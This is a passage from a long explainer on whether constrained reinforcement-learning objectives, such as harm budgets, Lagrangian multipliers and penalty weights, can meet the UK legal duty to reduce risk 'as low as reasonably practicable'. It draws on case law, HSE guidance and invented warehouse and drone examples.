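Evidence that appears later can still help to establish how large a risk was. In April 2013, inspectors visiting a Chevron installation in the North Sea believed that corrosion had weakened the stairs and gratings to the helicopter deck so badly that someone could fall through. One inspector tested a panel by striking it with a firefighting axe. The lead inspector then served a prohibition notice, an order to stop an activity until the company has dealt with a risk of serious injury. Chevron removed the metalwork that July and sent it for testing. All of it passed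 the British Standard strength test except the panel that the axe had damaged.

In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the inspector's argument that a tribunal hearing Chevron's appeal should consider only what he knew, or ought to have known, when he served the notice. The tribunal had to decide whether the stairs were dangerous on the day of the notice, and tests done later helped to answer that. Lady Black added that cancelling the notice implied no criticism of the inspector, who may have to act urgently on incomplete information.

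*Chevron* is compatible with *Baker* because it concerned the condition of some stairs, whereas *Baker* concerned what employers should have understood. Suppose investigators examine the drone fleet after a crash and find hairline cracks in several motors. The cracks could show that people had been at risk for months. To show that the company should have prevented the crash, the investigators would also need evidence of what it could have known beforehand, such as warnings from the manufacturer or cracks that an ordinary inspection would have found. Applying *Chevron* to a dispute over ALARP is an inference, since the case was about appeals against notices, but it follows the logic of both decisions.

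### What a trained policy knows

A training run scores outcomes. Typically, a computer simulates thousands of flights, records the harm in each and averages the results to estimate expected harm. On a single flight, a reckless manoeuvre that happens to end safely scores as well for safety as a careful one. Averaging over enough flights removes most of this luck. The result is a forecast, which is closer to the law's standpoint than a verdict on one accident would be.

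However, the forecast can miss rare events. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 simulated flights has the same 90% chance of containing no deaths, and then the policy learns nothing from that batch about avoiding them. Engineers can make rare dangers more frequent in the simulation and correct the average afterwards, but only for dangers they have thought to include. If the battery manufacturer has published a warning about failures in cold weather and nobody simulates the cold, the expected harm is calculated as if the warning did not exist, whereas a court would ask whether the engineers ought to have read it.

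Once the company deploys the policy with fixed weights, the numbers adjusted in training no longer change, so they reflect what was known when the policy was trained. The policy may still respond to new inputs, such as an updated map, and an agent built on a language model can read a new safety bulletin if someone gives it access. But if a competitor discovers a new kind of failure or parachutes become cheaper, the weights and the budget d that the designers chose stay the same. Someone at the company has to notice such changes and decide whether to retrain the policy, restrict the flights or ground the drones.

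British duty holders must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from using AI, according to the minutes of a January 2026 board meeting at the regulator, HSE (2026).

### What internal tests imply

*Baker* dealt with noise surveys and office memoranda, so applying it to an AI developer's internal tests requires inference. Suppose the software firm that trained the drone's policy discovers in testing that the aircraft loses track of its position near large steel buildings, and nobody outside the firm knows this. From then on, the firm would probably have greater than average knowledge. Even Lord Mance's narrower approach would seem to cover this, because the test uncovered a new fact. The result might count as the firm's knowledge even if its directors never saw it, because Judge Inglis relied on papers from the work studies department to decide what Pretty Polly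 knew. A court could also look at what the firm told the government. If the firm opposed a safety rule only because of its cost, as Courtaulds did, that could suggest it understood the danger.

The firm would have a reasonable time to respond, but perhaps not long. Judge Inglis allowed two years to introduce ear protection across whole factories. Lord Mance thought nine months would have been enough for Courtaulds if its duty had begun later, because by then it had surveyed the noise. A firm that could block flights near steel buildings with an afternoon's work would struggle to justify waiting months.

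Where no official code sets a clear limit for an AI system, a court could find that a developer ought to have known what an obvious test would have shown, even if it avoided the test. *Baker* gives some support to the worry that the duty rewards firms for not testing, since Judge Inglis held that employers were not in breach for failing to ask which workers were at risk and how great the risk was. But he excused them because an official code had given them a clear limit, and a developer without a comparable code would have much less to rely on.

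A passed test is useful evidence only about the conditions the developer tried. The drone company, as the operator, would not necessarily know what its supplier's files contained. But if a careful operator would have asked for the test results before flying over a town, the company could be judged as though it had read them.

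## What does a safety constraint inside an optimizer do?

A policy gets no extra reward for reducing expected harm below the constraint's limit, d, so a perfectly trained policy will cause expected harm up to that limit whenever more harm brings more reward. With a penalty weight, any remaining harm still lowers the policy's score.

### The constrained problem

Engineers usually describe the budgeted problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. A second score, the cost, records unsafe behaviour at each step. In this field "cost" means harm, not the money a company spends on safety.

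Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, add up both scores over an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. J_R(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns in an average episode, and J_C(π) is its average total cost, or expected harm. The problem is then to:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A common way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price. Engineers combine the two scores in a formula called the Lagrangian:

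L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the amount of reward the policy loses for each unit of expected harm. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule for the adjustment:

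new λ = old λ + η(J_C(π) − d), or zero if that would be negative

Here η is a small number that controls how fast λ changes. If the policy causes more harm than the budget allows, λ rises. If it causes less, λ falls, so a policy that is safer than the budget requires is penalized less for harm in the next round.

The process can settle only where the price has stopped moving. At the optimum, the policy and the multiplier satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

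λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0

Since λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0, at least one of the two factors must be zero. If J_C(π) − d is zero, the policy causes exactly as much expected harm as the budget allows. If λ is zero, the training objective gives harm no weight, and training could have chosen the same policy without a budget. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that a λ satisfying this equation exists if the agent may choose between policies at random and at least one policy has expected harm strictly below d.

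### Why the best policy spends its budget

In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result about when an agent will use the whole harm budget, d. If every policy that would be best without the budget causes expected harm greater than d, then every policy that is best with the budget causes expected harm of exactly d.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the budget for expected harm is 25, and an engineer believes that the best permitted policy is a cautious one with expected harm of 20. Without a budget, the best policy would be a reckless one that earns more reward and causes expected harm of 45. If the agent follows the reckless policy in one episode out of five, chosen at random, and the cautious policy in the rest, expected harm is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 25, which the budget allows. Expected reward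 is higher than under the cautious policy alone, so the engineer was wrong. The same argument rules out any other candidate for the best permitted policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

The optimizer would select the mixed policy whether the extra five units of harm produced a large improvement or a trivial one. But a duty holder applying ALARP would have to ask what the company would lose by avoiding those five units.

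The theorem covers all policies whose rule for choosing actions stays the same over time. A neural network may be unable to represent the best of these policies, and training may not find it, so experiments are needed to find out whether real agents use up their budgets.

### Do trained agents settle at the limit?

Spoor and colleagues tested this on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. They chose four navigation tasks in which a small robot must circle, reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. They trained each kind of agent ten times for 35 million steps and averaged the results over the last 5% of training. The table shows their results for agents that used the adjustment rule above.

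| Navigation task | Cost at limit 10 | Cost at limit 25 | Reward at limit 10 | Reward at limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 19.9 | 42.4 | 41.8 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 22.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Push | 8.9 | 25.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than doubled the harm in every task. The pattern was similar for simulated legged robots, where the limit applied to the number of steps they took above a speed threshold. With a limit of 25, they averaged between 22 and 28 such steps, and with a limit of 400, they averaged between 315 and 382.

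The extra harm came with much more reward in three of the navigation tasks, but with no extra reward in the Circle task. On that task, agents that Spoor and colleagues trained with a fixed multiplier, chosen for the limit of 25, averaged a cost of 4.8 and a reward of 45.2. The agents with an adjustable multiplier averaged a cost of 19.9, about four times as much, and earned slightly less reward. The budget did not discourage this because their cost was still below 25.

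Agents with less training often exceed the cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with five standard methods on the Goal task, mostly for three runs of a million steps each, and then tested each policy on 100 new episodes. With a limit of 25, four of the methods averaged costs between 47 and 55. The fifth averaged 19, but its reward was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three methods with the highest rewards. Shorter training probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of Spoor and colleagues, but the two teams also measured costs differently.

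*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a similar overshoot. After two million steps, agents using a standard Lagrangian method had a final training cost of 43.0 against a limit of 25. Agents that also received signals from a model that interprets images and text finished close to the limit, at 25.6. But in tests after training, the two groups had catastrophe rates of 12.5% and 11.3%, too close for the study to detect a difference.

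One reason is that an average can hide bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that causes no harm in 90 episodes and 100 units in each of the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within a budget of 25, although the harm in one episode in ten is four times the budget. Among their real agents, the method that averaged 19 on the Goal task averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

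Earlier work had found that agents tend to hover around the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) showed the cost and the multiplier rising and falling in turn, because the multiplier responds to accumulated violations. The paper damped these swings by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents navigate by sight, only a Lagrangian method consistently kept costs near the budget on the second difficulty level.

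Fan and colleagues treat stopping well short of the cost limit, d, as a defect to correct. Their method splits each change to the policy into two parts. One part raises reward while leaving cost roughly unchanged, and the other moves cost towards d. The second part therefore reduces harm when the policy is over the limit and increases harm when it is under. On a Goal task, two existing methods settled well below the limit, while the new method stayed closest to it and earned the most reward of the three.

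Fan and colleagues argue that an agent with unused budget could often collect more reward, provided that reward and harm rise together. However, their proof that the method brings expected harm to d holds even if the extra harm earns no reward. This is the intended behaviour for an engineer who regards d as a target, but the second part of the update pushes harm in the wrong direction if a duty holder regards d as the most it would ever accept.

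### Where the price of harm comes from

A multiplier and a penalty weight can look identical inside a training run, since both subtract reward in proportion to expected harm. What separates them is how the number arises. With a budget, the engineer chooses d and training finds λ. With a penalty weight, which can be called w, the engineer chooses the price and expected harm is whatever results:

maximize J_R(π) − w × J_C(π)

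At the optimum, λ is the reward the agent could gain from one more unit of permitted harm. Spoor and colleagues plotted this trade-off between reward and cost for each task by training agents at 25 fixed values of λ. The curves had different shapes, so the best λ depended on both the task and the limit. The loss to an injured person doesn't affect λ. To keep injuries at the limit d, λ rises or falls with the profit from driving fast.

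A penalty weight can include the injured person's loss, provided that reward and harm are in the same units. Suppose reward is profit in pounds, and the company sets w equal to the value of avoiding one unit of harm multiplied by a disproportion factor. Compare a riskier policy with a safer one. The safer policy gets the higher score if

profit lost < disproportion factor × value of the harm avoided

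British guidance uses this arithmetic for ALARP. *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), says that a measure is not worth doing if its costs divided by its benefits exceed the disproportion factor. Its example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using 2003 values for deaths and injuries, eliminating the risk would be worth £8,200. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate it.

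### Which factor should a company use?

The courts have never set a number for how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit before an organization may decline it. HSE publishes only rules of thumb, which go back to its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. It suggests a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

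HSE's major-hazards guidance, since withdrawn, used a sliding scale. The factor was at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with intolerable risk. Inspectors relied on professional judgment between those points. For pipeline operators, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 unless a member company already has its own.

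A single penalty weight cannot follow a sliding scale. If an engineer sets w using a factor of 3, the same factor applies to a policy that barely endangers anyone and to one whose risk is close to intolerable. The engineer could make the penalty grow faster than the harm, but would then have to specify how the factor changes with risk, which HSE leaves to case-by-case judgment.

HSE also does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine good practice or, according to the UKOPA checklist, to justify an intolerable risk. It expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, because they often have little information about how frequently accidents happen. The withdrawn guidance put the uncertainty in accident frequencies at a factor of ten or more. A training run that uses one value of w and one set of estimated injury rates does not include any of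 these checks, so somebody has to do them separately.

### An invented warehouse

Suppose a company runs automated vehicles in a warehouse where people also work. An agent controls the vehicles and can choose one of four speeds. The figures in this example are invented, including the £200,000 value of avoiding an injury. For comparison, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives current averages of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury and £45,600 for a non-fatal one that keeps someone off work for at least a week.

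The company uses a disproportion factor of 3, so its penalty weight is 3 × £200,000 = £600,000 per injury. Profit in the table excludes any allowance for injuries.

| Speed | Injuries a year | Profit a year | Profit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.05 | £470,000 | £440,000 |
| Medium | 0.06 | £490,000 | £454,000 |
| Fast | 0.10 | £500,000 | £440,000 |
| Very fast | 0.18 | £510,000 | £402,000 |

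An agent with a budget of 0.10 injuries a year chooses fast, the most profitable speed within the limit. An agent with the £600,000 penalty chooses medium, which has the highest figure in the last column.

The ALARP comparison also leads the company to medium speed if it considers one reduction at a time. Profit lost by driving more slowly counts as a sacrifice because the UKOPA checklist allows companies to include continuing production losses.

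- Slowing from very fast to fast costs £10,000 and prevents 0.08 injuries, worth £16,000. The benefit exceeds the cost even without a disproportion factor.
- Slowing from fast to medium costs another £10,000 and prevents 0.04 injuries, worth £8,000. The cost is 1.25 times the benefit, so the company must accept it.
- Slowing from medium to slow costs £20,000 and prevents 0.01 injuries, worth £2,000. The cost is ten times the benefit, so the company may refuse.

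This answer depends on the starting point. Slowing directly from very fast to slow would cost £40,000 and prevent 0.13 injuries, worth £26,000. The cost is about 1.5 times the benefit, so slow now appears reasonably practicable. The large benefit of the first reduction makes the poor value of the last one hard to see. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, inspectors were to judge all options against the same baseline, which could favour slow if the vehicles now run very fast. A penalty weight always gives the step-by-step answer here, so an engineer who uses one has chosen a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

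The last step also depends on the injury estimates. If slow driving prevented three times as many injuries as the company thinks, the cost would still be 3.3 times the benefit, just above the factor. If it prevented four times as many, the company would have to slow down.

Choosing a budget of 0.10 implicitly sets a price per injury. Going very fast would add £125,000 of profit for each additional injury, and dropping to medium would lose £250,000 of profit for each injury prevented, so fast is the best choice for any λ between those amounts. The company's £200,000 value lies in this range, so the budget happens to give the same result as ordinary cost-benefit analysis with no weighting towards safety. A budget of 0.06 would have selected medium, but the company would have needed the ALARP comparison, or something like it, to know that 0.06 was the right number.

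With only four speeds to choose from, the agent may be unable to reach its injury limit exactly. If the limit were 0.08 injuries a year, it would have to choose medium speed, which is 0.02 below the limit. If it could alternate, it would reach the limit by running at medium speed half the time and fast the other half.

Unlike the budget, the penalty does not cap injuries. If very fast driving earned £600,000 a year instead of £510,000, its profit minus penalty would be £492,000, and the penalized agent would switch to it. Injuries would triple from 0.06 to 0.18 a year. The agent with the 0.10 budget would still choose fast driving. *HASARD* reports the same limitation in its experiments, where agents that treated costs as negative rewards sometimes did reasonably well but had no guarantee of staying within the safety limit.

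### Adding a barrier

Now suppose a supplier offers a barrier between the vehicles and the walkways. It costs £5,000 a year and halves injuries at every speed. At medium speed it would prevent 0.03 injuries a year, valued at £6,000, so it is worth buying even without a disproportion factor. The case is stronger at higher speeds, and the law clearly requires the company to fit the barrier.

Neither agent can choose the barrier, because each can choose only among four speeds. Training compares only those speeds, and both agents can reach the best possible score in a warehouse that has no barrier, so the managers have to find the barrier and buy it.

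Suppose they do, and the company then retrains both agents with the lower injury rates.

| Speed | Injuries with barrier | Profit minus penalty, before the barrier's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.025 | £455,000 |
| Medium | 0.03 | £472,000 |
| Fast | 0.05 | £470,000 |
| Very fast | 0.09 | £456,000 |

With the barrier, the very fast speed causes 0.09 injuries a year, which is within the budget, so the budgeted agent moves from fast to very fast. Injuries would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 a year if the agent had stayed at fast, but they fall only to 0.09 because it speeds up. The company earns £5,000 more than before, even after paying for the barrier.

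The budget now makes no difference, because the agent would choose the very fast speed even without one. The budget's multiplier is zero, and the agent would not give up any profit to prevent an injury. Under the ALARP comparison, the company would have to slow the vehicles again. Returning to fast would cost £10,000 and prevent 0.04 injuries, worth £8,000. Slowing further to medium would cost another £10,000 and prevent 0.02 injuries, worth £4,000. The ratios of cost to benefit are 1.25 and 2.5, both below 3.

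The penalized agent stays at medium, and the barrier cuts its injuries from 0.06 to 0.03. But its score at medium is only £2,000 higher than at fast, so this result depends on the factor. With a factor of 2, the penalty would be £400,000 per injury. The agent would choose medium before the barrier and fast afterwards, and injuries would fall only from 0.06 to 0.05. This choice agrees with the step-by-step arithmetic at the same factor, but an inspector might still object, because HSE's withdrawn guidance treated any relaxation of existing controls as exceptional.

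The company could avoid the problem by lowering the budget to 0.03 when it fits the barrier. A careful company would do this, but someone has to notice that the old budget is now too high and work out the new one. If the company fits the barrier and does not retrain the agent, the vehicles will continue at fast and injuries will fall to 0.05. The problem arises if, at the next routine retraining, an engineer updates the injury rates but leaves the budget at 0.10.

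### A sensor that becomes cheaper

The company also considers a sensor that stops a vehicle when someone steps in front of it. With the barrier already in place, the sensor would prevent another 0.02 injuries a year at any speed. That is worth £4,000, or £12,000 after applying the factor of 3.

The first quotation is £40,000 a year, ten times the benefit, so the company may refuse to install the sensor, provided the quotation is honest. The UKOPA checklist does not allow a company to count the price of a deluxe version when a simpler one would do. If much of the cost comes from stopping work during installation, the company should show that installing the sensor during planned maintenance would not change the decision.

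A year later, another supplier offers the sensor for £8,000 a year, which is twice the benefit. The sensor would still fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company must buy it.

The price change does not affect either trained policy, because the sensor's price is not an input to either agent and does not change the reward for any of the four speeds. Retraining would make no difference, because the profits and injury rates are the same as when the sensor cost £40,000. The budgeted agent would still choose very fast, with 0.09 injuries a year, and the penalized agent would still choose medium, with 0.03. Both would score as well as before, but the company would breach its duty if it should have known about the new price and did not act on it within a reasonable time.

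## Could a better objective express the whole duty?

The warehouse agents missed the barrier and the cheaper sensor because nobody had included either device among their choices. An engineer could fix that by letting the agent buy both devices as well as choose a speed, while keeping its penalty of £600,000 per injury. When the sensor costs £40,000 a year, the agent buys the barrier, runs the vehicles at medium speed and does without the sensor. When the price falls to £8,000, it buys the sensor too, because preventing 0.02 injuries saves it £12,000 in penalties. These choices all satisfy ALARP.

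The engineer could also let the agent spend money on finding things out. Suppose a new quotation takes £500 of staff time to obtain, and there is a one in four chance that the sensor's price has fallen to £8,000, at which it would improve the agent's score by £4,000 a year. Asking is worth £1,000 on average in the first year alone, so the agent asks. The engineer can also update the injury rates and the penalty whenever the evidence or the law changes. With enough additions like these, the optimizer seems to do everything the duty requires.

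### Restating a duty as something to maximize

Some philosophers defend a more general version of this argument. It starts from consequentialism, which holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. This seems to conflict with ordinary duties, since most people think it can be wrong to break a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. To "consequentialize" the duty, a philosopher counts the broken promise itself as a bad feature of the outcome. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argued that this method works for any plausible moral theory. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) examines James Dreier's version of the claim, which is that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act.

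The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical way to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. For ALARP, outcomes in which the company has taken every required measure would rank above those in which it has left one out. An agent that maximized this ranking would always comply. But whoever wrote the ranking would already have to know which measures the law requires, which is what the company needs to find out. The £600,000 penalty is more useful because the agent can calculate an answer from profits and injury rates.

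Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that the recipe has limits. A moral theory amounts to maximizing a single ranking of outcomes only if it meets three conditions:

- The same options are right for anyone who faces the same choice.
- At least one option is always right.
- If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is never right in any other situation where the first is available.

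ALARP fails the first condition, because each duty holder must deal with the risks it creates. A drone company may not leave a required parachute off its own aircraft to pay for parachutes on two competitors' aircraft, even if that would save more lives. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown, that consequentialism can accommodate duties like this. In any case, an engineer who builds an agent for one company can count only the harm from that company's flights.

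ALARP meets the second condition, since it never demands the impracticable. (Even theories that fail it may not be beyond rescue: *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* offers five ways to restate theories in which every option is sometimes wrong.)

The third condition causes more trouble. Brown's example is a theory that permits any act producing at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. Under this theory, an act that produces 80 units of well-being is wrong if the alternatives produce 100 and 120, but permitted if they produce 100 and 60.

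ALARP appears to work in a similar way, if a company may always be safer than the law requires. If the vehicles in the warehouse with the barrier but no sensor can run at slow, medium or fast, then slow and medium are lawful. Fast is not, because slowing to medium would cost only 2.5 times the benefit. If the vehicles have no medium setting, slowing from fast to slow would cost £30,000 and prevent 0.025 injuries, worth £5,000. The cost is six times the benefit, so both fast and slow are lawful. A ranking that matches these verdicts must put slow above fast in the first case but level with it in the second.

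A defender could let the ranking change with the available options, but Brown objects that this would leave no single ranking to maximize. The engineer can avoid this dispute because an agent only has to choose one lawful option, not identify all of them. The penalized agent chooses medium when that setting is available and fast when it isn't, and both choices are lawful.

### Rewards without memory

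Research on training agents has a similar claim to the philosophers', called the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. Researchers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state of the surroundings, the agent's action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this kind of reward cannot express some tasks.

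One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, a robot might patrol two doors and have to lock exactly one of them. It has two acceptable policies, which are to lock the first door and leave the second open, or to do the reverse. If a reward makes the first policy optimal, then locking is a best action at the first door and leaving open is a best action at the second. If the reward also makes the reverse policy optimal, then both actions are best at both doors, and a robot that locks both doors, or neither, scores just as well. No Markov reward can therefore make both acceptable policies optimal without also making the unacceptable ones optimal.

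Tasks like this are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward.

Memory solves the problem of the doors, because a reward can penalize the wrong action at the second door if the state records what the robot did at the first. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal, and they credit later work by Abel with this kind of repair. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general tool for making it: a small program that moves between a fixed set of internal states as events occur and changes the reward accordingly. In the warehouse, the program could track the age of the sensor quotation and, once it is more than a year old, reduce the reward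 until somebody renews it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) likewise treats the theorem as a limit on one way of writing goals down.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a reward without memory can make any single policy optimal, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. To produce an acceptable policy of this kind, an engineer can give 0 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other. As with the philosophers' recipe, though, the engineer must already know the right action in every state.

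### Budgets and sliding scales

Skalse and Abate also considered tasks with several goals, such as profit and safety. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies correctly only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of the goals. A fixed penalty weight on harm meets this condition, but a limit on harm does not, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Lagrangian training can find a penalty weight under which the best policy within the limit scores highest, but the resulting reward still misorders some of the other policies.

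Bowling and colleagues trace the trouble with budgets to a principle called independence. If someone prefers A to B, they should still prefer A when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third outcome. Take the original warehouse, without the barrier, and a limit of 0.10 injuries a year. The budget ranks fast above very fast, which causes 0.18 injuries. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the warehouse opens that year, and a closed warehouse has no injuries and no profit. On average, fast then causes 0.05 injuries and earns £250,000, while very fast causes 0.09 and earns £255,000. Both are within the limit, so the budget now ranks very fast above fast. The ALARP comparison would not change, because the coin toss halves both the profit lost by slowing down and the number of injuries prevented.

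HSE's old sliding scale, on which the disproportion factor rises with the risk, is not a fixed weighted sum either, but engineers can still train an agent on it. Skalse and Abate point out that standard gradient methods should work for any smooth combination of the expected totals, and that other researchers have built algorithms for budgets.

Caution about rare disasters raises a similar difficulty. Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists represent this preference by applying a curved function to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, with the usual discounting of future rewards, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function across every possible course of events. One reason is that a cautious agent's best choice may depend on what it has already gained or lost. Bowling and colleagues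 give an example in which recording the earlier result in the state solves this problem.

### What the agent could have done

ALARP also depends on measures that the duty holder did not take. Skalse and Abate call a task "modal" if it concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, which it can obey without ever going back. They write a modal reward as

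R◇(s, a, τ)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and τ gives the probability of each next state after each action, so it describes how the environment works. An ordinary reward, R(s, a), leaves τ out. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does this in every environment.

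A modal reward is vacuous if one ordinary reward would give the same ranking however the environment worked. The first part is easy to prove because, once τ is fixed, R◇ depends only on s and a. The second part follows from the definition, so the important question is whether a reward based on ALARP would be vacuous.

The drone companies with and without a river route show that a better objective would not be enough. Suppose an agent can send a drone over the town, try the river, or keep it on the ground. The company wants to rank lawful policies above unlawful ones, and by profit within each group. If a cheap river route exists, flying over the town is unlawful, so the order is river, ground, town. If no such route exists and the company has taken every other required measure, flying over the town is lawful and ranks above staying on the ground.

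No ordinary reward produces both rankings. Flying over the town has the same results in both places, and so does staying on the ground, so whichever option scores higher in one place must also score higher in the other.

An ordinary penalty could still correctly rank flying along the river first where there is a river route, and flying over the town first where there is none. But where the river route exists, it would wrongly rank flying over the town above staying on the ground, which is the lawful fallback. This matters because training often fails to find the best policy, which is why Skalse and Abate study the whole ranking. An agent that never discovers the river route would keep flying over the town.

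The engineer could include a map of possible routes in the state, so that an ordinary reward could penalize flying over the town wherever the map shows an alternative. Skalse and Abate sketch a more automatic solution, in which the agent also learns how well it could perform other tasks from its current position. For the drone, one such task might be reaching the customer cheaply without crossing the town. The reward for flying over the town would then fall as the agent got better at avoiding it. They left building and testing this method to later work. It would also cover only alternatives the agent can carry out with its available actions, so a heavier parachute that nobody had added to those actions would not affect the reward.

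There may be no perfect way to write an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 methods and argues that none is both the most expressive and easy to use for training with current techniques.

### What people still have to supply

Most of these obstacles have an engineering solution, but each solution relies on information or judgments from outside the objective.

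| Part of the duty | Change to the objective | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Measures become cheaper | Add current prices to the state | A reliable source of prices |
| The company must keep reviewing its controls | Add memory of the last review | How often to review |
| Higher risk justifies greater disproportion | Use a penalty that grows faster than the harm | The scale, which HSE leaves to judgment |
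| Someone could have taken a safer option | Estimate the value of alternatives | The range of alternatives |
| The company ought to have known more | Let the agent pay for information | The standard of a reasonable company |

The last row is the hardest to automate. An agent looks for information when its existing beliefs lead it to expect the search to be useful. If it is confident that batteries are safe in cold weather, it sees no value in reading the manufacturer's warnings, but that confidence would not excuse the company in court.

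A company could try to fill all these gaps at once by training a model on past judgments to predict whether a court would find a breach, and rewarding the agent when the model predicts none. This might work well in routine cases if the predictions are good. But courts also rule on new situations, and the judges in *Baker* split three to two over the same evidence. The prediction would not bind a court, which would still expect the company to give its own reasons.

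### Making the right choices and discharging the duty

An objective could probably lead an agent to make the choices a compliant organization would make, if training succeeds and people supply good information. But an organization with such an objective would not necessarily have met its duty.

The duty depends on the measures actually in place. The company is in breach if training goes wrong and the vehicles run too fast, however good its objective was. If training goes well and every reasonably practicable measure is in place, the company has complied, even if nobody there understands how the agent reached its decisions. But section 40 would still require the company to prove that it had complied, and a high score would prove this only if the company could also justify the £600,000 penalty, the injury estimates and the list of measures the agent considered.

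Like the coal company in *English*, a company that relied on a training objective would probably still be liable if the result was unsafe. Memory and a richer state would improve the agent's choices, but the company would still owe the duty to the people at risk, and the government could still enforce it.

An engineer might also try to include enforcement by subtracting the expected fine from the reward. The agent would then break the law whenever the extra profit exceeded the expected fine. Raising the fine in the calculation would make this less common, but the agent would still treat the fine as a price, whereas the law forbids the breach even if a company is willing to pay it.

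Critics of consequentializing make a related point about explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, rather than wrong because they are bad. Similarly, an engineer may subtract points for a missing barrier because the company owes its workers that protection, but the penalty doesn't explain why the company owes it.

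The encyclopedia also describes philosophers who consequentialize for purely practical reasons. Seth Lazar restates his duty-based theory as something to maximize so he can apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain. He does not need the restated theory to explain why anyone has the duties. A company could use a training objective in the same way, to work out which measures ALARP probably requires, but it would still be accountable for whether it adopted them.

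## Which parts of the work can be given to a training objective?

Training suits choices that an agent makes repeatedly from a fixed list of actions, such as how fast to drive, how much distance to keep or when to stop. An ALARP decision also requires the company to find the hazards, estimate the risk, list measures that might reduce it, estimate the sacrifice each would involve, weigh that sacrifice against the safety gained, adopt the measures the law requires, record its reasons and review the decision later. The table shows what a trained policy could do at each of these eight steps, and how another AI tool, such as a language model that an engineer consults, could help.

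| Step | What a trained policy can do | How another AI tool can help | What neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find hazards | React to hazards that its sensors and training cover | Suggest accident scenarios and search simulations for failures | Whether the list is complete enough |
| Estimate risk | Predict the harm from its next action | Estimate error rates and how uncertain they are | Whether the data fit this site |
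| List measures | Compare its own actions | Search accident reports and suppliers' catalogues | Whether the search went far enough |
| Estimate sacrifice | Count delay and lost output | Collect and compare quotations | Which costs the company may count |
| Weigh | Apply a weight that people have set | Repeat the sum with other assumptions | The right weight, and who should bear the risk |
| Adopt | Carry out the chosen action | Draft orders and schedule the work | Who accepts the residual risk |
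| Record | Log what it did | Draft the written case | Whether the record is true and gives the company's own reasons |
| Review | Supply data on its performance | Watch for new warnings and lower prices | When to change or stop the activity |

### Searching for hazards and measures

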